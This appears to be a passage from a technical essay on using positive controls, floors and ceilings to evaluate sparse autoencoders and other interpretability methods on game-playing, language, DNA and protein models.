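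SAEs learn without labels, so the researchers needed a list of facts to look for afterwards. They called each one a *board-state property*, which is a yes-or-no question about the position, such as whether a knight is on f3. Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 properties for chess, and two kinds of disc give 128 for Othello.

The chess model, like Othello-GPT, distinguishes the pieces of the player to move from the opponent's. One SAE feature was active for a knight on e2 when black was to move, and for a knight on e7 when white was. The feature can be read as "the opponent's knight is one square in front of the opponent's back row". To avoid counting such features as errors, Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations only when white was about to move.

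### Two ways to score a dictionary

*Coverage* measures whether the dictionary has a single feature for each property. A feature counts as "on" when its activation exceeds some fraction *t* of its maximum. Its precision for a property is the share of positions with the feature on in which the property holds. Its recall is the share of positions with the property in which the feature is on. The F₁ score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are. For each property *g* in the list *G*, coverage takes the F₁ score of the best feature *i* at the best threshold, and then averages over the list:

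$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t} F_1(\text{feature } i \text{ at threshold } t;\ g)$$

*Board reconstruction* measures whether the features together determine the board. On 1,000 games, the researchers found every feature that was at least 95% precise for some property. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property held whenever any of its precise features was on. They then compared the predicted board *b̂* with the true board *b* at each position *x* in the test set *D*, ignoring empty squares:

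$$\text{Reconstruction} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \max_{t} F_1(\hat{b}_t(x);\ b(x))$$

Coverage and reconstruction scores can differ widely for the same dictionary. Suppose four features each respond to a knight on f3 combined with a different arrangement of pawns. Each is on in a separate quarter of the positions with that knight, and in no others. Each has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F₁ score of 0.4, so the knight adds only 0.4 to the sum for coverage. But one of the four is on whenever the knight is there, so reconstruction places it correctly every time. Karvonen and colleagues found many such features, including one for a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3.

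They compared the best SAE on each trained model with linear probes and with the best SAE on a copy of the model with random weights. The last row of the table, which is not in their paper, applies Garg's formula, (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor), to their numbers. The floor is the score of the SAE on the random-weight copy, and the ceiling is the linear probe's score.

| | Coverage, chess | Coverage, Othello | Reconstruction, chess | Reconstruction, Othello |
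|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on untrained model | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained model | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Share of the gap recovered | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

For chess coverage, for example, the share is (0.48 − 0.11) / (0.98 − 0.11), or about 0.43. Othello scores slightly higher than chess on raw coverage but lower after rescaling, because an SAE on the untrained Othello model already scores 0.27. On reconstruction, Othello scores higher both before and after rescaling.

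I would not lean on the reversal.

An appendix to the same paper gives lower scores for the chess board, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. With these scores, chess recovers 34% of the gap in coverage, the same as Othello.

The untrained model may also be too weak a baseline for Othello. An always-on feature would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to how often the property holds. About 53% of squares are empty, so each player's discs fill about 23.5% of the board on average, and an always-on feature would score up to about 0.38, compared with the untrained model's 0.27. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 properties can hold at once, so such a feature would score no more than 0.08.

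The difference between the two metrics is much larger than any of these corrections. A researcher who used Othello-GPT as a positive control and scored the SAE by reconstruction would conclude that it works almost as well as a supervised probe. If the researcher scored it by coverage, the same SAE would seem to miss most of what is there. Each conclusion is right about what its metric measures, because the dictionary contains nearly all the information about the board but mostly lacks a separate feature for each combination of square and owner. Researchers therefore have to decide before the test whether they expect a working method to recover the information or to represent each combination with its own feature.

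Aizi reported in 2024 that an SAE trained on Othello-GPT found only 9 of 180 board features. This does not necessarily conflict with Karvonen and colleagues' reconstruction score of 0.95, because a count of matching features is closer to a measure of coverage and depends on how good a match must be to count. Their score was also the best from hundreds of SAEs, so it is better evidence of what the technique can achieve than of what a researcher should expect from one attempt.

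Researchers normally judge an SAE by how few features it uses at a time and how well the model still performs on the reconstructed activations. By those measures, dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well. But the larger dictionaries scored higher against the known boards, as Karvonen and colleagues had expected given the dictionaries' greater capacity.

### Some facts about a game make better controls than others

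Even with perfect labels, a property can be too easy, or the model may not represent it. Karvonen and colleagues tested a further list of chess properties that matter for strategy, and their results make it possible to sort the useful controls from the rest. These are the reconstruction scores for the SAEs and the F₁ scores for the linear probes:

| Property | SAE, untrained model | SAE, trained model | Probe, untrained model | Probe, trained model |
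|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move has a queen | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Player to move is in check | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| En passant capture is legal | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| Player to move has a fork | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.68 |

The queen is a poor control because an SAE on the untrained model already scores 0.95, so a score of 0.97 on the trained model is almost no evidence that the model learned to represent the queen. The untrained model's score is presumably high because players tend to lose their queens late in the game and the activations encode how long the game has lasted.

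Being in check, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, looks ideal by comparison only because the floor comes from an untrained network. Chess notation marks a checking move with a plus sign, as in "Bxc3+", so the trained model needs to detect only the last symbol of the previous move. Garg's text-only classifier would do just as well and would give the right floor.

En passant is a better control. This pawn capture is legal only immediately after an opposing pawn has advanced two squares and landed beside one of the player's own pawns, so the model has to combine the last move with the position of its own pawns. The untrained model fails to do this. The SAE performs nearly as well as the probe.

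The chance to give check is useful because the SAE fails on it even though a probe can find it. The probe scores 0.93, against 0.19 on the untrained model, which is good evidence that the information is there, yet the SAE reaches only 0.27. The SAE's coverage is 0.54, barely above the 0.52 for an SAE on the untrained model.

The SAE scores badly on forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, but this result doesn't show whether the SAE missed something the model represents. The linear probe reaches only 0.68, and Karvonen and colleagues say further experiments are needed to determine whether the model represents forks at all. Six of their 15 kinds of property had probe scores below 0.95.

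The researchers also had to exclude pieces on their starting squares from the reconstruction score. Most pieces are still on those squares early in a game, so a method can predict much of the board from how far along the text is. Excluding them lowered the score of an SAE on the chess model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, from 0.52 to 0.01. The linear probe's score fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

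### Which name completes the sentence

Language has no equivalent of a full board state, but researchers can find small tasks whose relevant variables they can list. The best-studied is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, does this. Some attention heads detect which name occurs twice and where. Others, the *name mover heads*, use that information to skip the repeated name and copy the other one to the output.

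Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used this task to build a ceiling for SAEs. They described each prompt by three attributes: the name of the recipient (Mary), the name of the subject (John), and which of the two comes first. They then constructed a dictionary with one feature for each value of each attribute. The feature for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts with Mary as the recipient, minus the average over all prompts:

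$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{recipient} = \text{Mary}) - \text{mean}(a)$$

The dictionary approximates any activation as the overall average plus three features, one for each attribute. To change the recipient from Mary to Anna, the researchers subtract the feature for Mary and add the one for Anna. Computing the features by averaging works here because they chose the three attributes independently. If Mary had usually appeared with John, her feature would have included part of John's.

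A ceiling of this sort is useful only if it is high, so Makelov and colleagues tested it before they tested any SAE. They compared each edit with a full replacement, in which they swapped in the activations from a prompt that contained the new value. The model made the same prediction after both interventions more than 80% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it shows that the features can control what the model does.

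The ceiling assumes that the activations encode each attribute at least partly linearly. If the encoding is purely nonlinear, the attribute's averaged features shrink to zero as the data grow, so the dictionary would miss it, as would a linear probe. The edits worked here, so the assumption seems to hold well enough for the three attributes.

Makelov and colleagues then ran three tests to compare two kinds of SAE with this ceiling. One kind was trained on activations from the task's own prompts, and the other on activations from general web text.

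1. They replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still preferred the right name. They also removed the reconstruction and checked that the preference disappeared.
2. They tried to change an attribute by swapping a few SAE features, chosen by a search that ignored what the features might mean.
3. They looked for features that correspond to the attributes or to combinations of them, and checked whether those features affect the output as their descriptions imply.

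The task-trained SAEs were clearly worse than the supervised dictionary at preserving the model's behaviour, and the SAEs trained on web text were worse still. Swapping up to six features in a task-trained SAE could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient, whereas the supervised dictionary needed only one swap. The web-trained SAEs often needed 32 or more changes to have a detectable effect, no better than SAEs with dictionaries frozen at random values. Yet they contained many features with a clear interpretation in terms of the task, so a researcher who only checked for interpretable features would not have discovered how poorly they worked for steering.

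The result for the subject's name was less clear. The correct answer is the other name, so changing the subject often leaves the model's prediction unchanged, and making no edit usually gives the same prediction as the full replacement. The test therefore can't be used to distinguish a good edit from a useless one. The name mover heads were the only place where Makelov and colleagues could say that the SAE's features failed.

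### A concept hidden by a louder one

One of those heads provided the study's most useful finding for interpreting null results. The vector that determines where this head attends contains both the recipient's name and the subject's, and removing either changes the model's preference between the two names by about the same amount. The task-trained SAEs reliably learned features for individual recipients, but hardly any for individual subjects. Varying the dictionary size and sparsity pressure over a wide range did not help.

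Makelov and colleagues noticed that the supervised features for recipients were slightly longer vectors than those for subjects. An SAE is trained to minimise reconstruction error, and when it can use only a few features, capturing the larger ones reduces that error more. To test this explanation, they subtracted part of the recipient features from the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more features for subjects the SAEs learned.

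This is a false negative with a known cause. The model used the subject's name, but the SAE missed it because the recipient's name had a slightly larger component in the same vector. A positive control on the recipient's name would have passed without showing whether the SAE could detect the subject's name. A method's sensitivity can therefore differ between two variables even within a single attention head.

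### Separating facts about the same city

The indirect-object task has three attributes and one sentence pattern. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) assembled a broader set of controls from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, it includes 3,552 cities, each with a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude. They tested methods on Llama2-7B, generally using only facts that the model recalled correctly, so that it passed the performance check on each item.

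The task for a method is to find a feature that holds one attribute and no others. Suppose it proposes a feature for the continent. The researchers run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but set the proposed feature to the value it has in "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". They then make the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The *Cause* score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the *Iso* score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged. The overall score is their average:

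$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

| Method | Score on new entities (%) | Score on new prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Probe trained to erase the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

MDAS, the method that Huang and colleagues introduced, searches for a set of directions by training directly on swaps of this kind. Because it is trained both to change the target attribute and to preserve the others, it is a natural ceiling. Replacing the whole vector provides a floor, since it does not separate the attributes at all. The SAE recovers about 41% of the gap between the two on new entities and 28% on new prompts.

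Another possible floor is an edit that changes nothing. If the model answers the unedited prompts correctly, such an edit would have a Cause score of about 0 and an Iso score of about 100%. Its average would be about 50%, which is higher than the SAE's. The average alone therefore can't show whether the SAE found anything, and a laboratory that uses this control should look at the two scores separately.

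The highest achievable score is also uncertain. Huang and colleagues point out that a model might not store two attributes separately, in which case no method could score 100%. All five supervised methods they tried had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude. If the model doesn't store country and language separately, failing to separate them is the correct result. Continent and language could be separated, so that pair is a safer control.

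The comparison puts the SAE at a disadvantage in one respect, because its reconstruction is imperfect and the error enters the model along with the edit. The other methods rotate or mask the activations and can restore them exactly after the swap. Some of the SAE's lost points may therefore reflect damage to the activations rather than a failure to find the attribute.

### Harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a practically useful variable, whether a user is asking for something harmful. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. Their training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions, and included *jailbreaks*, text added to a prompt to get a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The harder test used different datasets, two jailbreaks absent from the probes' training data, and prompts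 that look harmful but aren't, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

A linear probe on the full activations had an AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the harder test. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fit it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the harder test. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

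Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activations. Compared with a probe on the original activations, its AUROC was about 0.002 lower on new prompts of the familiar kind and 0.048 lower on the harder test, or 0.039 lower after the SAE's further training. The reconstruction had lost information that the probe on the original activations could use.

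The linear probe shows that the model contains the information, so missing information can't explain the SAE's poor result. Smith and colleagues leave open the possibility that Gemma has no basic concept of harmful intent, and that the probe combines many other concepts, such as violence, danger and the style of a jailbreak. In that case, even an SAE that found all of the model's concepts would have no single feature for harmful intent, and the poor result would not mean that the SAE had missed one. In the terms used for Othello-GPT and the weekday ring, harmful intent is decodable, but nobody has shown that the model organises it as one feature or a few.

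The task is therefore a sound positive control for methods that should preserve or read the information, and the loss in the reconstruction counts against the SAE. It is a weaker control for methods that list a model's concepts, because the model may use a slightly different concept from the one the benchmark defines. A reader in the online discussion of the study suggested that the model might track "schmarmful" intent, an invented concept that has a correlation of 0.98 with the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. A method that found this concept would describe the model correctly but lose points on the benchmark.

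Marks, an interpretability researcher, raised a related objection in the same discussion. He argued that even an SAE that broke activations down perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that transfer better to new data, because that depends on whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts. One of the researchers replied that a large gap is still a bad sign, whether the cause is that harmful intent is not a real concept for the model or that the SAEs were poor. That is a reasonable judgment about the usefulness of SAEs, but Marks's objection still weakens the experiment as a positive control, which needs a result that a working method would definitely produce. Smith and colleagues themselves write that they are no longer sure that even an ideal SAE should have won.

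Even so, the study and similar results from other groups led the DeepMind team to give fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. The team did find one use for SAEs, which was spotting flaws in a dataset. In an early version of the data, a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers then removed this and other differences in formatting. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned the punctuation, and its high score would not have shown that Gemma represents harmful intent.

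### 113 tasks, and a defence of SAEs

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* because a single task can be unrepresentative. Each task is a yes-or-no classification of a short text, such as whether a tweet is happy or whether a named athlete plays basketball. They trained probes on SAE features from Gemma-2-9B and compared them with five standard methods applied to the raw activations. They repeated the main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

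Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options improves results. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on a separate validation set, because trying many SAEs and reporting the best on the test data would overstate their performance. With SAE probes available, the practitioner would have picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have fallen slightly. SAE probes also brought no average improvement with few training examples or unbalanced classes. With wrong labels in the training data, a direct comparison showed no advantage over ordinary logistic regression. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, such as by being in another language, SAE probes often did worse.

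The 113 tasks make this a broad test of usefulness, but not all of them are positive controls. One task is to decide whether a place is in Manhattan. As with Garg's New York coordinates, the names alone may reveal the answer, so a good score would be weak evidence that the model represents the borough. Another is to decide whether a headline appeared on the front page, and it is hard to say what a model would have to represent to do this. Kantamneni and colleagues write that the field has no ground truth for the concepts a language model uses, so they measured performance on tasks instead.

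The results also do not apply to every SAE. *Projecting Assumptions*, a paper on how SAEs relate to the geometry of concepts, argues that each type of SAE imposes constraints that determine what it can detect.

The experiments in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) included concepts that occupy different numbers of dimensions and concepts that are not linearly separable. Different types of SAE recovered different concepts, so a null result from one type is weak evidence about what another would recover.

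Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, offer a broader defence of SAEs. They argue that in all the tasks where SAEs had lost, the researcher named the concept in advance and asked the method to detect, produce or remove it. Many methods do this well. A probe trained on labelled activations has an advantage, because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the activations it came from. In their view, SAEs do better when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, such as when asking which properties of a headline predict how many people will click on it. An SAE provides a list of candidates, so nobody has to propose one first, as they would with a probe.

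The distinction explains why an SAE can lose to a linear probe and still be useful. It doesn't show that SAEs are good at discovery, and a few successful examples can't establish how often they miss something, because nobody knows everything an open-ended search should have found. To measure the miss rate, researchers need a positive control in which they know the answer but withhold it from the method.

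Board games come close to providing a positive control for unsupervised discovery. An SAE trained on Othello-GPT receives no labels, and coverage measures how well its features match a list of facts known to be in the model. On this measure, the best SAEs scored about a third of the way from floor to ceiling on Othello, and between a third and two-fifths of the way on chess. These figures may overstate how much SAEs would reveal without labels, because Karvonen and colleagues used the true boards to pick the best feature for each fact. Someone searching without labels would have to recognise that feature among thousands of others. A stricter control would give the features to a person who has not seen the list and count how many of the facts she identifies.

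## Controls from image, DNA and protein models

Biologists have recorded in public databases where many proteins bind to DNA, how they fold and what their parts do. To use these records as positive controls for models trained on DNA and protein sequences, researchers also need to know that the model represents the recorded structure. Even when a DNA sequence contains a known binding site, a model can predict the binding correctly from something else in the sequence.

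Scoring against a database can therefore penalize a sound method in two ways. It counts a failure when the model ignores the binding site and the method correctly doesn't report it. It also counts a false alarm when the method reports something real that the model represents but no biologist has recorded.

### Five proteins that bind DNA

In *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) ran a large test of this kind with transcription factors, which are proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each one attaches most readily to a short pattern of DNA letters, called its *motif*, and can usually still attach if the pattern varies somewhat.

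The researchers trained three existing DNA models of different designs (DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, or NTv3) to predict whether a given factor binds to a stretch of DNA. The positive examples were regions where laboratory experiments had detected binding, each centred on the peak of the signal. The negative examples came from elsewhere in the genome, had the same lengths and were spread similarly across the chromosomes. The researchers kept all sequences from chromosome 9 for testing.

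They then applied five explanation methods, which give each letter of the sequence a score for its importance to the prediction:

- *In silico mutagenesis* changes the letters one at a time and records how much the prediction moves.
- *LIME* perturbs random parts of the sequence and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.
- *Integrated gradients* adds up the prediction's sensitivity to each letter along a path from a neutral input to the real one.
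- *DeepLIFT* compares the network's activations with those on a reference input and traces the difference back to the letters.
- The *categorical Jacobian* measures how perturbing one position changes the model's predictions at the others. Zhou and colleagues averaged these effects to get one score per letter.

The motif positions came from a separate database, UniBind. For each sequence, the researchers took the window of the motif's length with the highest total importance and measured what share of the motif it covered. If a window covers 9 letters of a 12-letter motif, the overlap is 0.75.

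They chose five transcription factors to make different demands on the methods. The results are for NTv3, the most accurate of the three models on the task:

| Factor | Why they chose it | Accuracy of NTv3 | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Positive control with a strong motif | 95.0% | Above 0.5 for every method |
| MAX | Positive control with a strong motif | 88.5% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Resolution test: the motif has about 6 letters and is often inexact | 94.1% | 0.2 to 0.4, but near 0 for the categorical Jacobian |
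| SP1 | Composition test: binds in regions rich in G and C | 87.2% | Near 0 |
| TBP | Composition test: binds in regions rich in A and T | 85.3% | Near 0 |

A random window would also have a median overlap of zero. For a 10-letter motif in a 200-letter sequence, for example, it would cover about 5% of the motif on average and would usually miss it. The medians for MAX and GATA1 are therefore much better than chance, but a fairer baseline would be to always pick the middle of the sequence. That could do fairly well without any model, because the sequences are centred on the binding signal, where the motif is likely to be.

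CTCF worked as a positive control. All five methods tended to find the CTCF motif without access to its position, which is hard to explain unless NTv3 relied on the motif. A success like this is evidence about both the model and the methods, provided it beats the rule of guessing the middle of the sequence.

MAX failed as a positive control. Zhou and colleagues had described CTCF and MAX as easy cases in which any valid explanation method "must" succeed, but the overlap for MAX was about as low as for GATA1, which they had chosen as a difficult case. One likely reason is that MAX was a poor choice. They selected it for its long motif, but the motif's core, CACGTG, is only six letters long. The more general problem is that they chose it for what biologists know about the protein, before anyone had checked that the models rely on its motif. Model accuracy can't replace that check, since NTv3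 was more accurate on GATA1 than on MAX, but the overlap for GATA1 was no better.

### Did the methods miss the motif, or did the models ignore it?

The methods may have scored near zero on SP1 and TBP because they failed to find the motifs the models used. Alternatively, the models may have relied on the general composition of the sequence, in which case the methods had no motif to find.

The second explanation is possible because the negative examples did not match the positive ones in their proportion of G and C. SP1 binds in regions with a lot of both, so a model could get many answers right by counting Gs and Cs. An attribution that spreads importance over the whole sequence would describe such a model correctly but get a low overlap score.

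Zhou and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on the motif's position. They masked the letters of each sequence in order of importance and tracked the model's prediction. If a method has identified the letters that matter, the prediction should fall quickly. On SP1 and TBP it hardly fell for any of the five methods, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that none reliably identified what drove the predictions.

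But the prediction would also hold up under masking if it didn't depend on any small group of letters. A model that counts letters still has most of its evidence after the 20 most important ones are masked. To interpret the result, a researcher would need a ceiling, the fastest fall in the prediction that any order of masking could produce.

A more direct approach is to change the sequence in ways that affect the motif and the composition separately:

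1. Scramble the letters within the motif and leave everything else alone. The composition stays the same, so a large fall in the prediction means that the model uses the motif.
2. Shuffle the whole sequence. This destroys the motif and any others nearby but keeps the letter counts. If the model still predicts binding, composition is enough for it.
3. Train a simple classifier on letter counts alone. Its accuracy is the floor for the task, and if it comes close to 87% on SP1, the accuracy of NTv3 is no evidence that the model learned the motif.
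4. Retrain the model with negative examples that match the positive ones in composition, which removes the shortcut.

A sequence may contain several copies of a motif, so researchers have to scramble all of them. A scramble may also create a new binding site, so they should average over several scrambles. With images, researchers can avoid some of these problems by inserting the shortcut themselves.

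Researchers can also use the first test to turn a doubtful control into a good one, by keeping only the sequences in which scrambling the motif sharply lowers the prediction. Suppose a model relies on the motif in 30% of the SP1 sequences, and a method finds it in 80% of those and in none of the rest. The method's success rate is 24% when scored against the database, with a median overlap of zero, but 80% when scored only on the sequences where the model uses the motif.

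In their guidelines for laboratory experiments, Zhou and colleagues define positive controls as cases where the model and prior knowledge agree on which regions are important. By that definition, neither CTCF nor MAX was a verified control when the study began. The agreement also has to be established without the explanation methods being tested, and scrambling allows this.

The study's other main finding is that the methods often contradict each other, which can be shown without any ground truth. Averaged over models and factors, the rank correlation between two methods' scores ranged from −0.02 (integrated gradients and the categorical Jacobian) to 0.37 (mutagenesis and LIME). These correlations overstate the disagreement, because most letters in a sequence hardly matter and their order is largely noise. Comparing only the 20 most important letters is more informative. The closest pair,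 DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, shared about 13 of those 20 letters (a Jaccard index of 0.494).

### What most genomics papers report

Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 to find out how genomics researchers check their explanations. Of these, 86% used only one explanation method. Nearly half relied on someone judging by eye whether the output made sense, and 2.81% tested it in a laboratory. Most papers showed one to three successes, typically without reporting how many other cases the researchers had examined.

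A language model extracted these figures from the papers. One of the researchers checked 100 papers by hand and agreed with the language model 98% of the time, averaged over four categories, so extraction errors are unlikely to change the overall findings. However, the search terms were broad enough to match a paper that used "feature importance" to "predict" gene expression with a simple statistical model, so the survey describes machine learning in genomics generally, not only research on neural networks.

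### Contact maps in protein models

For proteins, there is much better evidence that the model represents the target structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids, also called residues, that folds into a particular shape. Residues far apart in the chain may end up next to each other. A *contact map* is a table that records whether each pair of residues touches, which usually means that certain atoms in the two residues are within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other.

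A protein language model learns to fill in hidden residues in sequences, without seeing a folded structure. When two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to fit, so the two tend to change together over evolution. Learning which residues are coupled in this way helps the model predict a hidden one from its partner, so training can teach it about contacts.

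Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, tested whether contacts can be read from the attention heads of ESM-1b, a protein model with 650 million parameters. For each input, an attention head produces a table of how strongly each position draws on every other position, which has the same form as a contact map. Vig and colleagues had already found a correlation between attention and contacts. Rao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to only 20 proteins with known structures, with one weight for each of the 660 heads, and tested it on 14,842 other proteins.

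They scored it on long-range contacts, which are between residues at least 24 positions apart. For a protein with *L* residues, they counted how many of the *L* most confident predictions were right. They compared it with Gremlin, a standard program that infers contacts from families of related sequences.

| Source of the prediction | Correct long-range contacts |
|---|---|
| Gremlin, given the sequences ESM-1b learned from | 31.3% |
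| Gremlin, given better sequence families | 39.3% |
| ESM-1b, single best head | 29.3% |
| ESM-1b, plain average of the five best heads | 35.0% |
| ESM-1b, weighted combination of heads | 41.1% |
| ESM-1 with 6 layers, weighted combination of heads | 13.2% |

The regression is very unlikely to have learned the task itself. It had one weight per head and used the same weights for every pair of residues, so it could not have learned from 20 proteins how thousands of others fold. A plain average of five heads did nearly as well. Rao and colleagues also trained the regression on Gremlin's predictions instead of real structures, and it still got 39.9% right.

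The last row of the table shows that the control depends on the model. An older, smaller model with the same training objective contains far less information about contacts, so a method that finds few contacts in it may be correct. Rao and colleagues also found that contact precision rose steadily during training as the models got better at predicting hidden residues. This is good evidence that the contact information comes from training rather than architecture.

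ESM-1b may represent the coupling between residues rather than the contact itself. Zhang and colleagues later concluded that protein language models mainly store patterns of residues that evolved together, rather than the physics of folding. The result with Gremlin's labels fits this, since Gremlin also measures coupling.

The difference matters because not all touching residues are coupled, and coupled residues may not touch in the recorded structure. Rao and colleagues looked at one protein for which ESM-1b predicted contacts far from any in its contact map. The protein works as a pair of identical chains, and the model had predicted contacts between them. The map covered only one chain, so these real contacts counted as errors.

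For a method applied to the activations, the right ceiling is therefore the map that can be read from the model, not a perfect map of the protein. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (Parsan, Yang and Yang, 2025) used this ceiling for SAEs trained on ESM-2, the successor to ESM-1b. It compared contacts extracted from the model before and after replacing its activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and the second set of scores closely followed the first. The contacts were extracted with the categorical Jacobian, the method that had a median near zero on GATA1. Zhang and colleagues introduced that method to find coupled pairs, and a motif is not a pair, so its failure on GATA1 is weak evidence about how well it finds them.

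Parsan and colleagues also tested the reconstruction in ESMFold, a program that predicts a protein's full structure from ESM-2's activations. Its predictions for 17 proteins differed from the experimental structures by an average of 2.9 ångströms when it received the original activations from a single layer, 3.2 with the SAE's reconstruction of that layer, and 15.1 with no activations. The SAE recovered about 98% of the gap by Garg's formula, (15.1 − 3.2) / (15.1 − 2.9).

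Even so, the structures predicted with and without the SAE differed by 3.1 ångströms on average, with a standard deviation of 4.4, which suggests large changes in at least a few proteins. As with the board games, an SAE can preserve the information without having a separate feature for any of it.

### Matching features to a protein database

To find out what individual features represent, researchers compare them with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have labelled the parts of many proteins. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on the smallest version of ESM-2 (8 million parameters) and compared roughly 10,000 features per layer with 433 labels. They counted a feature as matching a label if its F₁ score for that label was above 0.5.

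Simon and Zou had to change the usual way of calculating recall because features are often narrower than the labels. One feature was active at just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a functional unit of several hundred residues, and nowhere else. Its precision was 1, but its recall was 0.011 and its F₁ score only about 0.02. They decided to count a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the recall to 1. This is sensible for a feature that recognises a domain by two telltale residues, but it means readers can't tell from a high score whether the model represents the whole domain or only a small, well-preserved piece.

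Up to 2,548 features in a layer matched a label, covering up to 143 labels. At most 46 single neurons in a layer did, covering at most 15 labels. Simon and Zou also trained SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. No features in these SAEs matched a Swiss-Prot label, though hundreds responded to a particular amino acid. Amino acids therefore don't work as a positive control, since they are visible in the input and features for them appear even when the weights are shuffled. The Swiss-Prot labels pass this check, but many protein domains also have recognisable sequence patterns, so a classifier that sees only the sequence would be a stricter baseline.

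The roughly 290 labels without a matching feature are harder to interpret. Simon and Zou's SAEs may have missed them, or a model with 8 million parameters may not represent them. Parsan and colleagues provide a clue by comparing two sizes of ESM-2, using SAEs with the same dictionary size and sparsity. Their two types of SAE matched 72 and 95 of 476 labels on the small model, and each matched 233 on the model with 3 billion parameters.

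Since the method stayed the same, much of the small model's shortfall is probably due to the model itself. But the large model's activations might also be easier for an SAE to break down. Simon and Zou's higher count for the small model, on a slightly different list of labels, suggests that the choice of SAE matters too. Training probes on labels for every Swiss-Prot concept in both models would help settle this, as Karvonen and colleagues' probes did for the chance to give check in chess.

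*ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses biological annotations during training to align chosen features with chosen concepts. This could produce more useful features, but those concepts can no longer serve as a control for unsupervised discovery. An SAE trained with the labels is partly a supervised probe, so the fair comparison is with other probes. To test discovery, researchers would have to leave some concepts out of training and check whether the remaining features represent them.

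### What does an unlabelled feature mean?

Swiss-Prot labels fit fewer than 20% of the features in Simon and Zou's SAEs. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) annotated 93.5% of the features in layer 4 of the same small version of ESM-2, using dictionaries of about the same size.

Most of the new annotations describe the shape of the protein. For each residue, Setlur and colleagues took the 21 residues around it in the predicted structure and summarised them in 44 numbers, such as how sharply the chain bends and twists there. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where each feature is active. A feature counted as annotated if the classifier did significantly better than it would with the active positions shuffled within each protein. By this standard, geometry alone was enough to annotate 92.8%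 of the features in layer 4.

But "significantly better than shuffled" is a much weaker requirement than an F₁ score above 0.5. Features are active on only about 1% of residues, so a classifier can beat the shuffled version even if most of its positive predictions are wrong, and Setlur and colleagues separate significance from predictive strength. The 44 numbers also include a rough summary of which amino acids are nearby. Some amino acids are more common in certain shapes, so features that respond only to an amino acid could pass the test. Running the same test on the features from Simon and Zou's shuffled-weight model would be a good check. If most of them also counted as geometric, the 92.8% would be weak evidence about what ESM-2 learned.

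The share of features with a label therefore depends heavily on how loosely a researcher defines a match. It does not measure how much of the dictionary is meaningful, and a feature may lack a label for several reasons:

- It may represent real biology that the database lacks. Simon and Zou found a group of features without Swiss-Prot labels that responded to glycosyltransferases, a known family of enzymes.
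- It may represent something that helps the model to predict residues but has no name in biology, such as a common combination of letters.
- It may be an artefact of the SAE that corresponds to nothing in the model.

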